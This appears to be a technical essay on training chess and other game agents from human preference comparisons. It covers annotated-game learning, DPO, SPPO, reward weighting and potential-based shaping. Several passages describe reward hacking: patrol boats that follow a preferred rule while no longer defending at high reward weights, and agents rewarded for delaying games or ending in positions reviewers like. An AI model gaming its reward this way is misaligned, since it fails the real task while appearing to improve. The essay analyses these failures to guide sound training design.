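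The "?" on the queen move to g6 produces no comparison by itself, because the program needs a second marked move from the same position. Annotators often don't supply one. Wirth and Fürnkranz found 86,767 annotated games, with 1.67 million annotated moves, in a commercial database of more than five million games. These yielded 190,143 usable comparisons, or about two per annotated game. The annotators were mostly grandmasters, who could take as long as they liked and consult books, colleagues or computers.

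To learn from the comparisons, Wirth and Fürnkranz used Cuckoo, a strong open-source chess engine. Its evaluation function multiplies each of 16 features of a position, such as the difference in material or the safety of the kings, by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(p) = \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(p)$$

Here φᵢ(p) is the value of feature *i* in position *p*, and *wᵢ* is its weight. If the annotator ranks position *p* above position *q*, then *f*(*p*) − *f*(*q*) should be positive, which means that

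$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(\varphi_i(p) - \varphi_i(q)\big) > 0.$$

A standard ranking algorithm searches for weights that satisfy this condition for as many pairs as possible. The researchers put the learned weights into Cuckoo, changed nothing else, and had the versions play each other.

The learned weights agreed with the annotators on 65.1% of comparisons not used in training, while Cuckoo's original hand-tuned weights agreed on 66.2%. A neural network that could combine the features in more complicated ways reached 68.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

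The original and learned weights agreed with the annotators almost equally often, but the original weights played much better. The original engine had a rating of 2966, and a version with random weights had 2332. The learned versions were rated roughly between 2520 and 2640, and they generally improved as the number of comparisons grew. Even the best of them, 326 points below the original, could expect to score only about 13% against it. Agreement on annotated moves is therefore a poor guide to playing strength, because it measures performance only on the positions that annotators chose to discuss, and a chess program can also lose games in other positions.

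### Why positions taught the program more than moves

The workshop paper *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2014) added the position symbols. If an annotator marks a moderate advantage for White after move 20 and equal chances after move 30, the program ranks the first position above the second from White's side. It compares positions only within one game, because one annotator may call an advantage moderate when another would call it decisive. Even so, the same 86,767 games yielded 5.05 million comparisons of positions, about 58 per game.

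In a tournament with two seconds per move, the versions that learned from position comparisons played much better than those that learned from move comparisons. Learning from both brought no further gain over position comparisons alone. Wirth and Fürnkranz conclude that the move comparisons only add more of the same kind of information.

Position comparisons may have done better partly because there were more of them. The smallest set of position comparisons in the tournament had about 500,000, more than twice as many as the largest set of move comparisons. Nobody tested the two types with equal numbers of comparisons, and in the 2012 study the program was still improving when the move comparisons ran out.

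The kind of comparison probably also matters. Two moves from one position usually lead to similar boards, so each pair provides evidence about only a few weights. In the 2012 data, the castling feature had the same value for both members of the pair in 84.6% of pairs, and one bishop feature did in 99.7%. The learned weights for both features were unstable. Positions ten or twenty moves apart differ in many more ways, often including material.

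These results don't show that a reviewer's time is better spent on positions. An annotator who marks ten positions in a game makes ten judgements, but the program can form up to 45 pairs from them. The 5.05 million comparisons therefore come from far fewer separate judgements, and one careless symbol affects every pair that includes that position.

### What annotators leave out

Going from 500,000 position comparisons to five million barely changed the program's strength, since 500,000 are plenty for setting its 16 weights. But the program was still much weaker than the original Cuckoo, which adds up the same 16 features in the same way. Better weights therefore existed, but the algorithm did not find them from the comparisons.

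Wirth and Fürnkranz examined the learned weights and found that the program undervalued basics such as the value of the pieces. They suspected that annotators comment on unclear positions. Annotators rarely write that a player who is a queen down with nothing in return is losing, so the program gets few such examples to learn from.

Examples of unequal material may be misleading as well as scarce. When an annotated position has unequal material, it is often because a player gave up a piece for an attack and the annotator is explaining why it worked. A program trained mainly on such positions will get data in which the side with fewer pieces does surprisingly well.

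To test their suspicion, Wirth and Fürnkranz created artificial positions in which one side was obviously losing. They took each position that an annotator had called decisive, removed a random piece other than a pawn or king from the losing side, and treated the result as even worse for that side. This added 3.41 million comparisons. The versions trained with these comparisons outplayed all the others at every training set size, but still did not match the original engine. Since ten times as many ordinary comparisons had barely helped, the improvement must have come from the content of the new pairs rather than their number.

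Another source of hopeless positions, the boards on which players had resigned, did not improve play any further. The artificial positions may already have taught the program what it was missing. Another possible reason is that an artificial position differs from its original by exactly one piece, so the program can hardly learn the wrong lesson from it, while a resigned position differs from earlier ones in dozens of ways.

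Reviewers of an agent's games can also be expected to comment on the surprising sacrifice and the subtle mistake but skip the 30 sensible moves. If a reward model learns only from their remarks, its data will contain no evidence that those moves were good. Wirth and Fürnkranz recommend combining annotations with other kinds of training such as self-play, where game results penalise losing a queen even if no one mentions it.

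The annotators' written comments also went unused. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) use annotations to train a language model to write such comments, but this produces no comparisons.

### Which position does the judgement describe?

A reviewer's judgment often depends on a position that is not yet on the board. In the running example, the reviewer prefers the pawn move to g6 because the king move to h8 eventually loses a rook. But if the program calculates its features right after each move, material is the same in both positions, and only the placement of the king and pawn differs. The program will then learn that a king in the corner is bad or that a pawn on g6 is good, neither of which the reviewer meant.

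If the program instead follows the reviewer's line until White has won the rook, it credits the resulting difference in material. The same problem arises when the program stops partway through an exchange.

In 2012, Wirth and Fürnkranz played out the annotator's suggested line, searched seven plies further, and then continued until no obvious captures remained, a procedure known as *quiescence search*. In 2014 they compared several ways of handling the annotator's line. Stopping at the end of it, without a quiescence search, worked best in every test. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that the annotator had judged exactly that position, while a further machine search leads to one the annotator may never have considered.

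A reviewer's form should have room for the moves she expects to come next. If she writes only "g6 is better", her comment doesn't show which later position she had in mind.

### Comparing positions without a judge

*DeepChess* obtained comparisons of positions without asking people to judge them. Its training program picked one position at random from a game White won and another from a game Black won, and labelled the first as better for White. The positions came from 640,000 games in a computer-chess collection. The team left out drawn games, because including them had not helped, and skipped positions where the next move was a capture, because the opponent usually recaptures. Taking ten positions from each remaining game gave 3.86 million positions, enough for more than six trillion pairs.

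Many of these labels are wrong. If White was losing on move 20 but won because Black blundered on move 40, the position on move 20 is still labeled as good for White. DeepChess relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. On average, positions from games that White won are better for White.

The trained network picked the position from White's win in 98% of the validation pairs. That figure is doubtful because many early positions are about equal, whoever later wins. Each game had also supplied ten positions, and the team held out individual positions rather than whole games, so nearly every held-out position probably had others from the same game in the training data. The network may therefore have scored well partly by recognising the games. Its results in play are more convincing. The team replaced the hand-made evaluation function in Falcon, a grandmaster-level engine, with the network.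 The new version beat the original by 51.5 to 48.5 over 100 games, although its evaluation ran four times more slowly. With four times as much thinking time, it won by 63.5 to 36.5.

DeepChess also learned what pieces are worth. The team tested it on pairs of nearly identical positions in which one side lacked a piece, and it handled these easily. Random sampling explains this well, since it includes dull and lopsided positions as readily as interesting ones. The network also had far more weights than Cuckoo's 16, so sampling is not the only difference between the two projects.

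The same method would do little to correct a particular mistake such as the king move on h8, because a game result doesn't provide an alternative move. If the agent usually wins anyway, most positions after that move will come from wins and be labelled favourable.

DeepChess also lacks the guarantee of consistent rankings that Tesauro built into his network. It extracts features from each position separately but then passes both sets through four shared layers, so nothing in its design prevents it from preferring position A to B, B to C, and C to A.

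### Clips and whole games

In video games, the agent often acts many times a second and no single action matters much, so people compare short clips instead of two moves from the same position. If the clips start from different situations, a viewer may prefer the one in which the agent was already ahead, even if it played worse from there. Starting both clips from the same saved moment would avoid this, where the game allows it.

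A whole game contains everything relevant to the result, but comparing whole games yields very little information per hour of reviewing. If the agent makes 40 moves in each of two games, a single preference has to account for 80 decisions. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward for a complete run equally among its steps and proves that this does not change which policy is best. But equal division brings back the credit assignment problem, because a blunder gets the same reward as a brilliant move from the same run.

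Swamy and colleagues found that training the reward model on short clips instead of complete runs helped in some tasks and hurt in others. They used simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, with a program standing in for the human judge.

Some preferences concern the order of events, which a short clip cannot show. For example, a reviewer might want an agent to attack early and play safely once it is ahead. In one test of a similar preference, the agent had to collect as much reward as possible but stay below a limit in the last quarter of the run. A reward model that scored each step and added up the scores often failed to teach this behaviour, while a method that compared complete runs directly succeeded consistently.

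### When playing styles form a circle

Comparing whole games often means comparing playing styles. Styles can beat each other in a circle, which a single score per style can't represent. For example, an attacking style might beat a building style in 90% of games, the builder might beat a defender in 60%, and the defender might beat the attacker in 70%.

A Bradley–Terry model still produces scores. If every pairing is compared equally often, it ranks the styles by their overall share of wins, which is 60% for the attacker, 55% for the defender and 35% for the builder. It predicts that the attacker beats the defender about 53% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. Reinforcement learning on these scores would push the agent to attack in every game, and an opponent who defends would then win 70% of games.

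Pooling answers from reviewers who like different styles can also produce circles, even when each reviewer is consistent. Suppose a third of reviewers rank attack first, building second and defence third, another third rank building first, defence second and attack third, and the rest rank defence first, attack second and building third. Two thirds then prefer attack to building, two thirds prefer building to defence, and two thirds prefer defence to attack.

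Swamy and colleagues look for a *minimax winner* instead of a best style. This is a mixture of styles that does at least as well as any alternative in a direct comparison. In the example, it attacks in one game out of seven, builds in two and defends in four. Against an opponent who always defends, it wins

$$\tfrac{1}{7}(0.3) + \tfrac{2}{7}(0.6) + \tfrac{4}{7}(0.5) = 0.5$$

of its games, and it also scores exactly half against a pure attacker or a pure builder. The style that the Bradley–Terry model ranked first is the one that the minimax winner uses least.

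Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, finds such a mixture without fitting a score to each style.

1. The agent produces a new run of play.
2. A judge compares it with each of the agent's recent runs, typically between 10 and 100 of them.
3. The reward for the new run depends on the share of these comparisons that it wins.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent, and the new run replaces the oldest one in the set.

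If the agent attacks too often, its recent runs are mostly attacks, so a defensive run wins most of its comparisons and earns a high reward. The agent shifts towards defence until building starts to win more comparisons, and the cycle continues. Finding the mixture is a contest between two players, each trying to produce play that the judge prefers to the other's. Because both players face the same problem, Swamy and colleagues could prove that one agent is enough if it competes with its own earlier play. The guarantee applies to the agent's average behaviour over training, so the final version may still favour one style.

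The test used three groups of simulated judges whose combined preferences formed a cycle over three options. The method came very close to the minimax winner, while the reward model typically led the agent to always choose the same option. None of the experiments used human judges, and none of the tasks was a competitive game.

Human reviewers would struggle to supply this many comparisons, since every new run needs at least ten. A program trained to predict their answers could do the comparing instead, but it would repeat any mistakes it had learned. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the judge's answers at random, their method matched the reward model in some tasks and did noticeably worse in others, because a reward model averages out random mistakes over many comparisons. The ordinary reward model may be the better choice for non-experts who make many such mistakes but whose preferences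 rarely form cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

### What to ask reviewers for

To correct a particular decision, reviewers should compare two moves from the same position. This identifies the choice that needs to change. It also avoids circular preferences between playing styles (A over B, B over C, C over A) and unfair comparisons between clips that start from different positions. If the agent's evaluation function is wrong about a whole type of position, comparing different positions is more useful, because it varies features that would be the same after either of two moves from one position.

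Some of the comparisons should involve positions too uninteresting for reviewers to choose themselves. A program has to add these, as Wirth and Fürnkranz did by removing pieces. This is easy and safe in chess, because removing a piece from the losing side does not help it. Other games need their own equivalent, and an artificial position can mislead if it could never occur in play. Asking people about ordinary moments sampled from the agent's games would avoid this problem but take more of their time.

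The positions should also include ones the agent reaches, because grandmasters' games contain few of the strange positions that a self-trained agent gets into. Comparisons also go out of date, as they did for the Pong agent. When Swamy and colleagues stopped updating the reward model partway through training, performance consistently declined. A large archive of annotated games is a reasonable place to start, but it cannot replace new comparisons from the agent's recent play.

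Reviewers need a way to call two moves equal, because otherwise a reviewer who sees no difference has to guess. Wirth and Fürnkranz extracted 271,925 pairs of marked moves in 2012 and left about 30% out of training because they were ambiguous or gave both moves the same rank. A stated tie is useful for training, since the Bradley–Terry loss then pulls the two moves' scores together.

Judging two moves equal is also different from not knowing which is better. Chess annotators have one symbol for equal chances and another for an unclear position, and Wirth and Fürnkranz included only the first in their ranking. Non-experts will probably need an "unclear" option more often than grandmasters do, and a form with "equal" but no "unclear" would record their uncertainty as a judgement that the two moves are equally good.

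## How do human comparisons change the way a trained agent plays?

The most direct test would be to measure how an agent that already plays well does against a set of opponents, train it further on people's comparisons of its play, and then measure it again. A limited search of research preprints, with no query specific to board games, found no such experiment, though one may exist. In the closest studies, programs make the comparisons, people write comments instead of comparing, or the aim is a preferred style of play rather than a stronger one.

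In StarCraft, *O-MAPL* (2025) reports a win rate of 94.5% in one battle scenario for agents that learned from comparisons. But a language model made those comparisons, and the paper compares win rates between training methods, not for one agent before and after it learned from comparisons. *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) collects feedback from people playing Street Fighter II, but a language model uses it to pick the player's next opponent from an archive of trained agents, so the feedback doesn't change any agent. In *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards* (2024), written rules ranked runs of play by style. Ranking the longer of two runs higher when their rewards were equal produced an agent that played for longer. The other rules, including one for beating the opponent quickly, did not give satisfactory results.

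### Comments during training

The closest thing to a direct test with people is *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained three agents to prepare and deliver a salad in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Training paused at most five times for a person to watch recordings of the agents and write a comment. A language model identified the agent the comment was about and filled in a template to turn the comment into an extra reward. For example, a comment that the red chef should be responsible for the onion became a penalty that grew with the red chef's distance from the onion.

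In a kitchen where the agents had to work from separate sides, the full method averaged 102.7 points, compared with 43.1 when people commented only at the start. The same learning algorithm without comments reached 27.4. (Another comparison in the paper gives the full method 164.8 points in this kitchen, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it is large either way.)

The method also checks people's advice against the game's own reward. After each round, the program gives the newest comment more weight if the agents' score has gone up and less if it hasn't. Without this adjustment, the average fell from 102.7 to 68.7. When Wang and colleagues supplied the false comment that the agents had completed two salads and had nothing to improve, the agents did only slightly worse than agents trained without comments. Advice to do something harmful would be a harder test, since this comment included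 no advice to change anything. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss from bad comments is bounded, but not that it is small, and the proof assumes that the program measures each change in performance accurately.

That assumption would often fail in chess. If correcting the king move to h8 changes the result of one game in a thousand, the measured change in results after a round of training would be mostly luck, so the program would raise or lower the weight it gives to good advice almost at random.

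### Reweighting an evaluation function

The simplest agent to change is an engine like Cuckoo. Wirth and Fürnkranz used comparisons to learn all the weights in its evaluation function, but a developer can also start from the weights of an engine that plays well and adjust them:

1. The program follows each of the two moves to the position that the reviewer had in mind.
2. It scores both positions and calculates *P*, the Bradley–Terry probability of the reviewer's actual choice.
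3. It changes every weight a little:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(1 - P)\,\big(\varphi_i(p) - \varphi_i(q)\big)$$

4. The engine searches with the new weights.

Here *p* is the preferred position, *q* is the rejected one, and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose an engine has only two features, material with a weight of 1 and king safety with a weight of 0.3. Capturing a pawn gains one unit of material but loses two units of king safety, so it scores 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. Leaving the pawn scores 0, so the engine captures it. The reviewer would have left the pawn, a choice to which the engine gave a probability of 0.40. With a learning rate η of 0.5, her comparison lowers the weight on material to 0.70 and raises the weight on king safety to 0.90. The capture now scores −1.1, so the engine leaves the pawn.

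But both weights apply to every position. Before the correction, the engine would not have given up a pawn for one unit of king safety, since −1 + 0.3 is −0.7. It now scores that exchange at +0.2 and will give pawns away for small gains in safety. A smaller step would reduce this damage, and so would including comparisons the engine already gets right. But an evaluation function with few weights often can't correct one judgement without changing many others. A neural network has far more weights and can make finer distinctions, though its weights also affect many positions.

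### Adding a reward model to the win signal

For agents that learn by reinforcement learning, it is more common to fit a reward model first and then continue training the agent with it. Christiano and colleagues explained that such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that having people judge all of it would be far too expensive. The reward model can score any number of new games after people have judged a few.

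Training then follows the standard loop, except that the agent starts from its current policy and the reward for each game is the result plus *w* times the reward model's score.

The weight *w* determines what happens when people's preferences conflict with winning. Suppose that, in some position, a quiet move wins 50% of games and a sacrifice wins 62%, but reviewers like the quiet move and the reward model scores it 0.3 higher. If the agent maximises its probability of winning plus *w* times the score, it chooses the quiet move when

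$$0.50 + 0.3w > 0.62, \quad \text{or} \quad w > 0.4.$$

The agent still plays the sacrifice when *w* is 0.3, but at 0.5 it stops doing so and gives up 12 percentage points of winning chances every time it reaches this position, even though training is working as designed.

The threshold of 0.4 depends on the units and on how often the reward model gives a score. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the sacrifice is worth 0.24 more than the quiet move, and the threshold doubles to 0.8. If the reward model scores every move and quiet play earns just 0.02 more per move, the difference over 40 moves is 0.8. The threshold for outweighing the same 12 points then falls to a *w* of 0.15, so a weight that looks harmless for one decision can change how the agent plays whole games.

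Scoring every move can also reward delay. When people compare clips of equal length, adding 0.1 to the score of every move leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons fit both versions of the scores equally well. In training, however, the added 0.1 would give the agent 2 extra points for a game that lasts 20 moves longer.

This assumes that the sacrifice wins 62% of games. If the agent overestimates it and the true figure is 45%, the reviewers are right, and their preference moves the agent towards the better move sooner than the win signal would. But the same *w* applies in both cases, so if it is large enough to correct the agent's mistakes, the agent will also learn the reviewers' mistakes.

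One compromise is to drop the extra reward before training ends. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) describes football agents that first trained with various hand-written rewards and then, in the final phase, only with the reward for scoring, so that the other rewards would not constrain them from winning. The final phase gives an agent time to unlearn bad advice. The agent may also unlearn good advice about situations that seldom occur in self-play, because it sees few results that reinforce that advice. People also sometimes tuned an agent by hand to stop a particularly bad behaviour, or picked which policies to continue training, which the paper warns makes the procedure hard to reproduce. Such informal corrections may be common, but nobody can measure how much they helped without a record of the judgements.

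Developers can also leave the reward alone and add the disputed positions to self-play, as the developer of the Go program KataGo has done.

### What happened in a pursuit game

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*, measured an agent's success before and after this kind of training. In their simulation, five patrol boats defend an island from five faster boats that try to reach it. The defenders had already trained to intercept the attackers, and the researchers wanted them to follow a preferred style without getting worse at defending.

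A script written by ChatGPT judged the boats, although the paper's title suggests that people did. It labelled each defending boat good or poor according to one of three rules: stay inside a circle, avoid crossing another defender's path, or take on one attacker each. Every good boat then counted as better than every poor boat from the same game. Kim and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these comparisons and continued training for a tenth as long as the original training.

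| Rule | Successful defence, before | After | Rule followed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the circle | 85.3% | 84.7% | 67.7% | 72.4% |
| Avoid crossing paths | 85.3% | 89.5% | 38.6% | 45.0% |
| One attacker each | 85.3% | 88.7% | 51.6% | 59.9% |

The boats followed every rule more often, and they defended the island better in two cases out of three. Kim and colleagues explain this by how each rule relates to the task. Scores for avoiding crossed paths and for having each boat take one attacker tended to rise with the original reward (correlations of 0.31 and 0.20), while scores for staying inside the circle tended to fall (−0.22). So a preference for a style can improve results if that style also helps with the task.

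However, the gains of three to four points may come from the extra training time rather than the human comparisons. The paper gives no results for boats that trained just as long on the original reward alone. The attackers also head straight for the island and never learn to evade, so the experiment doesn't show how well the new style would work against an opponent that adapts to it.

The researchers also varied the weight on the reward model, the equivalent of *w*. Successful defence stayed roughly stable with weights up to 5, but fell to 0% at 25 and above, both for boats trained to stay inside the circle and for those trained to take one attacker each. As the weight grew, the boats trained to stay inside the circle followed that rule steadily more closely, even when they no longer protected the island, so anyone tracking only how well they followed the rule would have seen progress. This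 is the extreme form of the conflict in the chess example.

The reward model predicted the preferred option for the crossing rule 99.3% of the time when the labels described single boats, but only 80.6% of the time when they described the whole team. For the simpler circle rule, it reached 99.9% with either kind of label. A team that breaks a rule usually contains some boats that kept it, and a label for the whole team does not distinguish them from the boats that broke it.

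### Replacing the win signal with a preferred style

*Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents ALIGN-GAP, a method meant to make a strong agent play like a particular group of players, such as cautious beginners or people who race to finish. It removes the original reward completely by the end of training, and it needs only ten recorded games from the group.

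In this method, a program makes the comparisons instead of people. It pairs clips from the recordings with clips of the agent's play and always labels the recorded clip as better. The reward model therefore learns to distinguish the recorded players from the agent by any traits that set those players apart, including mistakes. If the recordings came from weak players, the model would reward the agent for making their typical blunders.

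Training the agent on this reward model directly often failed. On one simulated running task, the target program scored about 105 points, and an agent that switched to the reward model at once ended close to zero. Liu and colleagues made two changes. They subtracted the score of the actions that the original agent would have taken in the same situations:

$$R_{\text{calibrated}} = R(\text{new actions}) - R(\text{old actions})$$

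This resembles comparing two moves from one position. The agent earns nothing for behaviour it already had. They also replaced the game's reward gradually:

$$R_{\text{total}} = (1 - \alpha)\,R_{\text{game}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{calibrated}}$$

Here α rises from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. With both changes, the agent finished within one point of the target on the same running task. ALIGN-GAP matched the target better than the competing methods on 17 of 21 tasks.

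Liu and colleagues' "human players" in the running tasks were also programs, trained with different priorities. People took part only in the evaluation, where their rankings of the methods largely agreed with the rankings from the known rewards (a correlation of 0.87). Liu and colleagues describe their Atari recordings as human data, but the public dataset they name appears to be a log of games that a program played while learning.

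The Atari results show how different this goal is from stronger play. The original Pac-Man agent averaged 2,252 points, and the three groups it had to resemble averaged 148, 207 and 522. After training, the agents averaged about 282, 339 and 576. Losing about three quarters or more of the original score counts as success because the target groups had low scores. None of these tasks had a learning opponent, so the experiment provides little evidence about competitive play beyond the danger of changing the reward too suddenly.

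### Teaching an agent one route

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies a navigation task in *Bleeding Edge*, a competitive four-against-four console game, rather than match play. At the start of the game, a player runs across a small island to one of three pads that launch them into the main area. The researchers wanted an agent to choose one particular pad reliably. The agent had learned by imitating 9,875 hours of human play and reached some pad in 56% of attempts. After further training on 300 successful runs, it reached one in 89% of attempts, with no strong preference among the three.

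A program then supplied the comparisons, ranking any run to the preferred pad above a run to another pad, and both above a failure. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs above longer ones. About 100 comparisons were enough to train a reward model that predicted over 90% of the program's preferences on new runs. Jelley and colleagues estimate that people could label that many in less than an hour. They started the reward model from the agent's own network, which worked better than giving it a random summary of each image. Because perfectly consistent comparisons do not determine the scale of the scores, they also rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, a detail they call crucial and often overlooked.

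The agent then played 9,600 more runs, about a day of game time. After each run, training made the actions the agent had just taken more likely, in proportion to the run's score. The agent learned to choose the left pad consistently when the program preferred it, but when the program preferred the right pad, the agent reached only about a 40% rate of choosing it in the same time.

The two tasks look equally hard, so Jelley and colleagues checked the agent's earlier runs. Only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad had begun from the right-hand starting points. From those points, the agent almost never earned the reward, so training had almost no successful runs to reinforce. They solved this by first training the agent to imitate the 20% of its sample runs that the reward model scored highest.

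The same thing can happen in a board game. If the chess agent tries the pawn move to g6 only once in ten thousand games, the reward for playing it is given too rarely to affect its play, however accurate the reviewer's judgement is. Someone first has to make the agent try the move, for example by starting training games from the position just after it.

This experiment shows that a few consistent comparisons can redirect a trained agent. However, a program made the comparisons, the goal was a preferred route, and the researchers didn't report any match results.

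### Updating the policy directly

A program can also train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected moves, without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, usually called DPO. The paper's human evaluation used text summaries.

1. The program keeps a frozen copy of the old policy.
2. For each comparison, it calculates how much more or less likely the new policy makes each move than the old one did.
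3. It adjusts the new policy so that the preferred move gains on the rejected one.

If π(*a*) is the new policy's probability for a move, π₀(*a*) is the old policy's, and *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the preferred and rejected moves, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_0(a^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_0(a^-)}\right)$$

This formula comes from the same goal as reinforcement learning with a reward model and a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. With that penalty, the best new policy has a simple form:

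$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the score *r*(*a*) and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss. The loss doesn't contain the score, so there is no need to fit a separate reward model.

The chess example shows what β does. The old policy plays the king move 60% of the time, the pawn move 30% and all other moves combined 10%. If the pawn move scores 1 point higher than every other move, the best new policy is as follows:

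| Penalty | Pawn to g6 | King to h8 | Other moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| β = 2 | 41% | 50% | 8% |
| β = 1 | 54% | 40% | 7% |
| β = 0.5 | 76% | 21% | 3% |

With a strong penalty, the agent still plays the losing move half the time. A weaker penalty corrects more of this error but also makes mistaken comparisons more harmful.

In practice, the penalty restrains DPO less than this table suggests. If every reviewer prefers the pawn move, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two moves grows, until training ends. The loss also depends only on that gap. If training cuts the pawn move from 30% to 20% and the king move from 60% to 10%, the loss improves, but 70% of the agent's choices are now moves that no reviewer compared. An agent that searches has some protection, because the search may reject a bad suggestion from the policy. But it may also reject a good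 one if the evaluation function still overrates the position after the king move.

DPO did badly in a small poker test by Polasa, Kraiduang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching AI Agent to Play Poker Strategically Through Preference Optimization*. They used near-optimal programs as teachers to try to strengthen play in two small poker games. Their main measure was *exploitability*, roughly how much an opponent who knew the agent's policy and answered it perfectly would win on average, so lower is better. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, a language model scored 0.326 before training and 0.758 after DPO, while an agent that picked legal actions at random scored 0.458. A method that penalised both differences from the teacher's policy and choices the teacher valued less lowered the model's score to 0.213.

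Comparisons of single actions may suit poker poorly. A good player must sometimes bluff, and when perfect play mixes two actions, both have the same expected value. Comparing them cannot show how often to use each, and a policy that learns always to prefer one becomes predictable. But Polasa and colleagues used simplified, single-step versions of DPO and the other methods, trained each only three times, and tested on very few Kuhn poker situations, so their results are weak evidence against DPO in general.

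### Shaping rewards without changing the best policy

A developer who wants people's judgements to speed up learning, without ever overruling the win signal, can use *potential-based reward shaping*. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described its guarantee in 1999. The method gives every position *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. When play moves from position *s* to position *s′*, the agent receives an extra reward of

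$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. It equals 1 in a game where only the result matters. An evaluation function trained on comparisons of positions can serve as Φ.

The guarantee follows from adding up the extra rewards over a game. With γ at 1, and positions *s₀* to *s_T*, the sum is

$$\big(\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

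The potentials of the states between the first and the last cancel out. If every finished game has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(*s₀*), however the agent played. This adds the same amount to every policy's value, so it cannot change which policy is best. The potentials also cancel when the discount factor is below 1.

In the earlier example, suppose the position after the quiet move has a potential of 0.3, and the starting position and the position after the sacrifice have potentials of 0. The agent gains 0.3 when it plays the quiet move but loses it again by the end of the game, so the quiet move is still worth 0.50 and the sacrifice 0.62. Multiplying the potential by a thousand makes no difference. Shaping therefore can't impose a preference that conflicts with winning. It can't even break a tie between two styles that win equally often, whereas a small ordinary bonus would.

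The guarantee also holds in games with opponents, because the extra rewards still add up to −Φ(*s₀*) whatever the opponent does. The agent's best reply to each opposing strategy therefore stays the same. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping doesn't change a game's *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The proof doesn't cover what an agent learns in limited training. In games with several equilibria, shaping may change which one the agents reach.

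Shaping can change how fast the agent learns. If reviewers' comparisons lead Φ to score Black's position lower after the king moves to h8, because the rook is then in danger, the agent receives a penalty on that move instead of thirty moves later, when it loses the game. This helps with credit assignment. If the reviewers are wrong, the agent initially learns to prefer worse moves and needs more games to recover, so it may not recover fully within a fixed training budget. The developer also has to set the potential Φ to 0 for finished games. Otherwise the agent can get more reward by ending the game in a position that reviewers like, even if it loses.

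The pursuit, ALIGN-GAP and console-game experiments did not use potential-based shaping, which makes sense because each was meant to change what the agent preferred. Potential-based shaping looks like the safer choice for correcting a competitive agent's errors when reviewers' judgement is uncertain.

### What a fair test measures

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from feedback than to how users can tell whether their feedback improved a policy. A fair test has to measure the error the feedback was meant to correct, the agent's overall strength and any new errors from training, because each can change without the others.

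Testers can measure the correction by starting many games from positions where the agent used to go wrong, including some that reviewers never saw, and counting how often it now chooses the better move. They should also play these games out, since a reviewer's suggested move may not win more often.

Measuring overall strength takes many more games. An improvement of 10 Elo points raises the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.4%, and distinguishing that from luck takes roughly 4,800 games if none end in a draw. The opponents should include several different agents as well as the old version, because the new agent might beat its predecessor but lose to other agents. For comparison, another copy of the old agent should train for the same extra time on the win signal alone, a check missing from the pursuit study.

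New errors are easy to overlook in an average. In a robotics experiment from *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), an AI system edited a robot's policy, and successes in 64 held-out trials rose from 11 to 27. The edit fixed 22 failures but broke 6 trials that had previously succeeded. Tests of a corrected game agent should likewise count both fixes and new errors, over a broad sample of positions that includes ordinary ones unrelated to the correction.

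Developers can then reject a harmful update and keep the old policy. In *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026), a language model revised simple game-playing policies, and 12.4% of its revisions to a Pong policy counted as regressions. In a pole-balancing task, changing two numbers by 0.3 or less cut the average reward from 436 to 173, so the program kept the original policy. Developers who choose the best of many updates this way need new games for the final measurement, because the chosen version may just have been lucky in the games used to select it.

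## Does correcting one known error prevent similar ones?

The best-documented attempts to correct an agent by adding disputed positions to self-play come from KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program. Its developer, David Wu, and other Go players have repeatedly identified situations that it misplays, and Wu has had it play training games from them. People choose these positions, but self-play determines which moves are better. Because this is not preference learning, KataGo's history provides no evidence about reward models, but it does show how far a correction spreads once someone has noticed an error.

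### Starting positions and hints

An ordinary self-play game starts on an empty board. To correct a known error, the developer changes where some of the games start:

1. A person finds a position that the agent misplays, for example in a human game or in a loss to an unusual opponent.
2. The training program loads this position as the start of a self-play game.
3. The agent plays both sides to the end and searches before every move.
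4. Training moves the evaluation function towards the result and the policy towards the moves that the search favoured.
5. The updated agent plays the next games, some of them from the same position.

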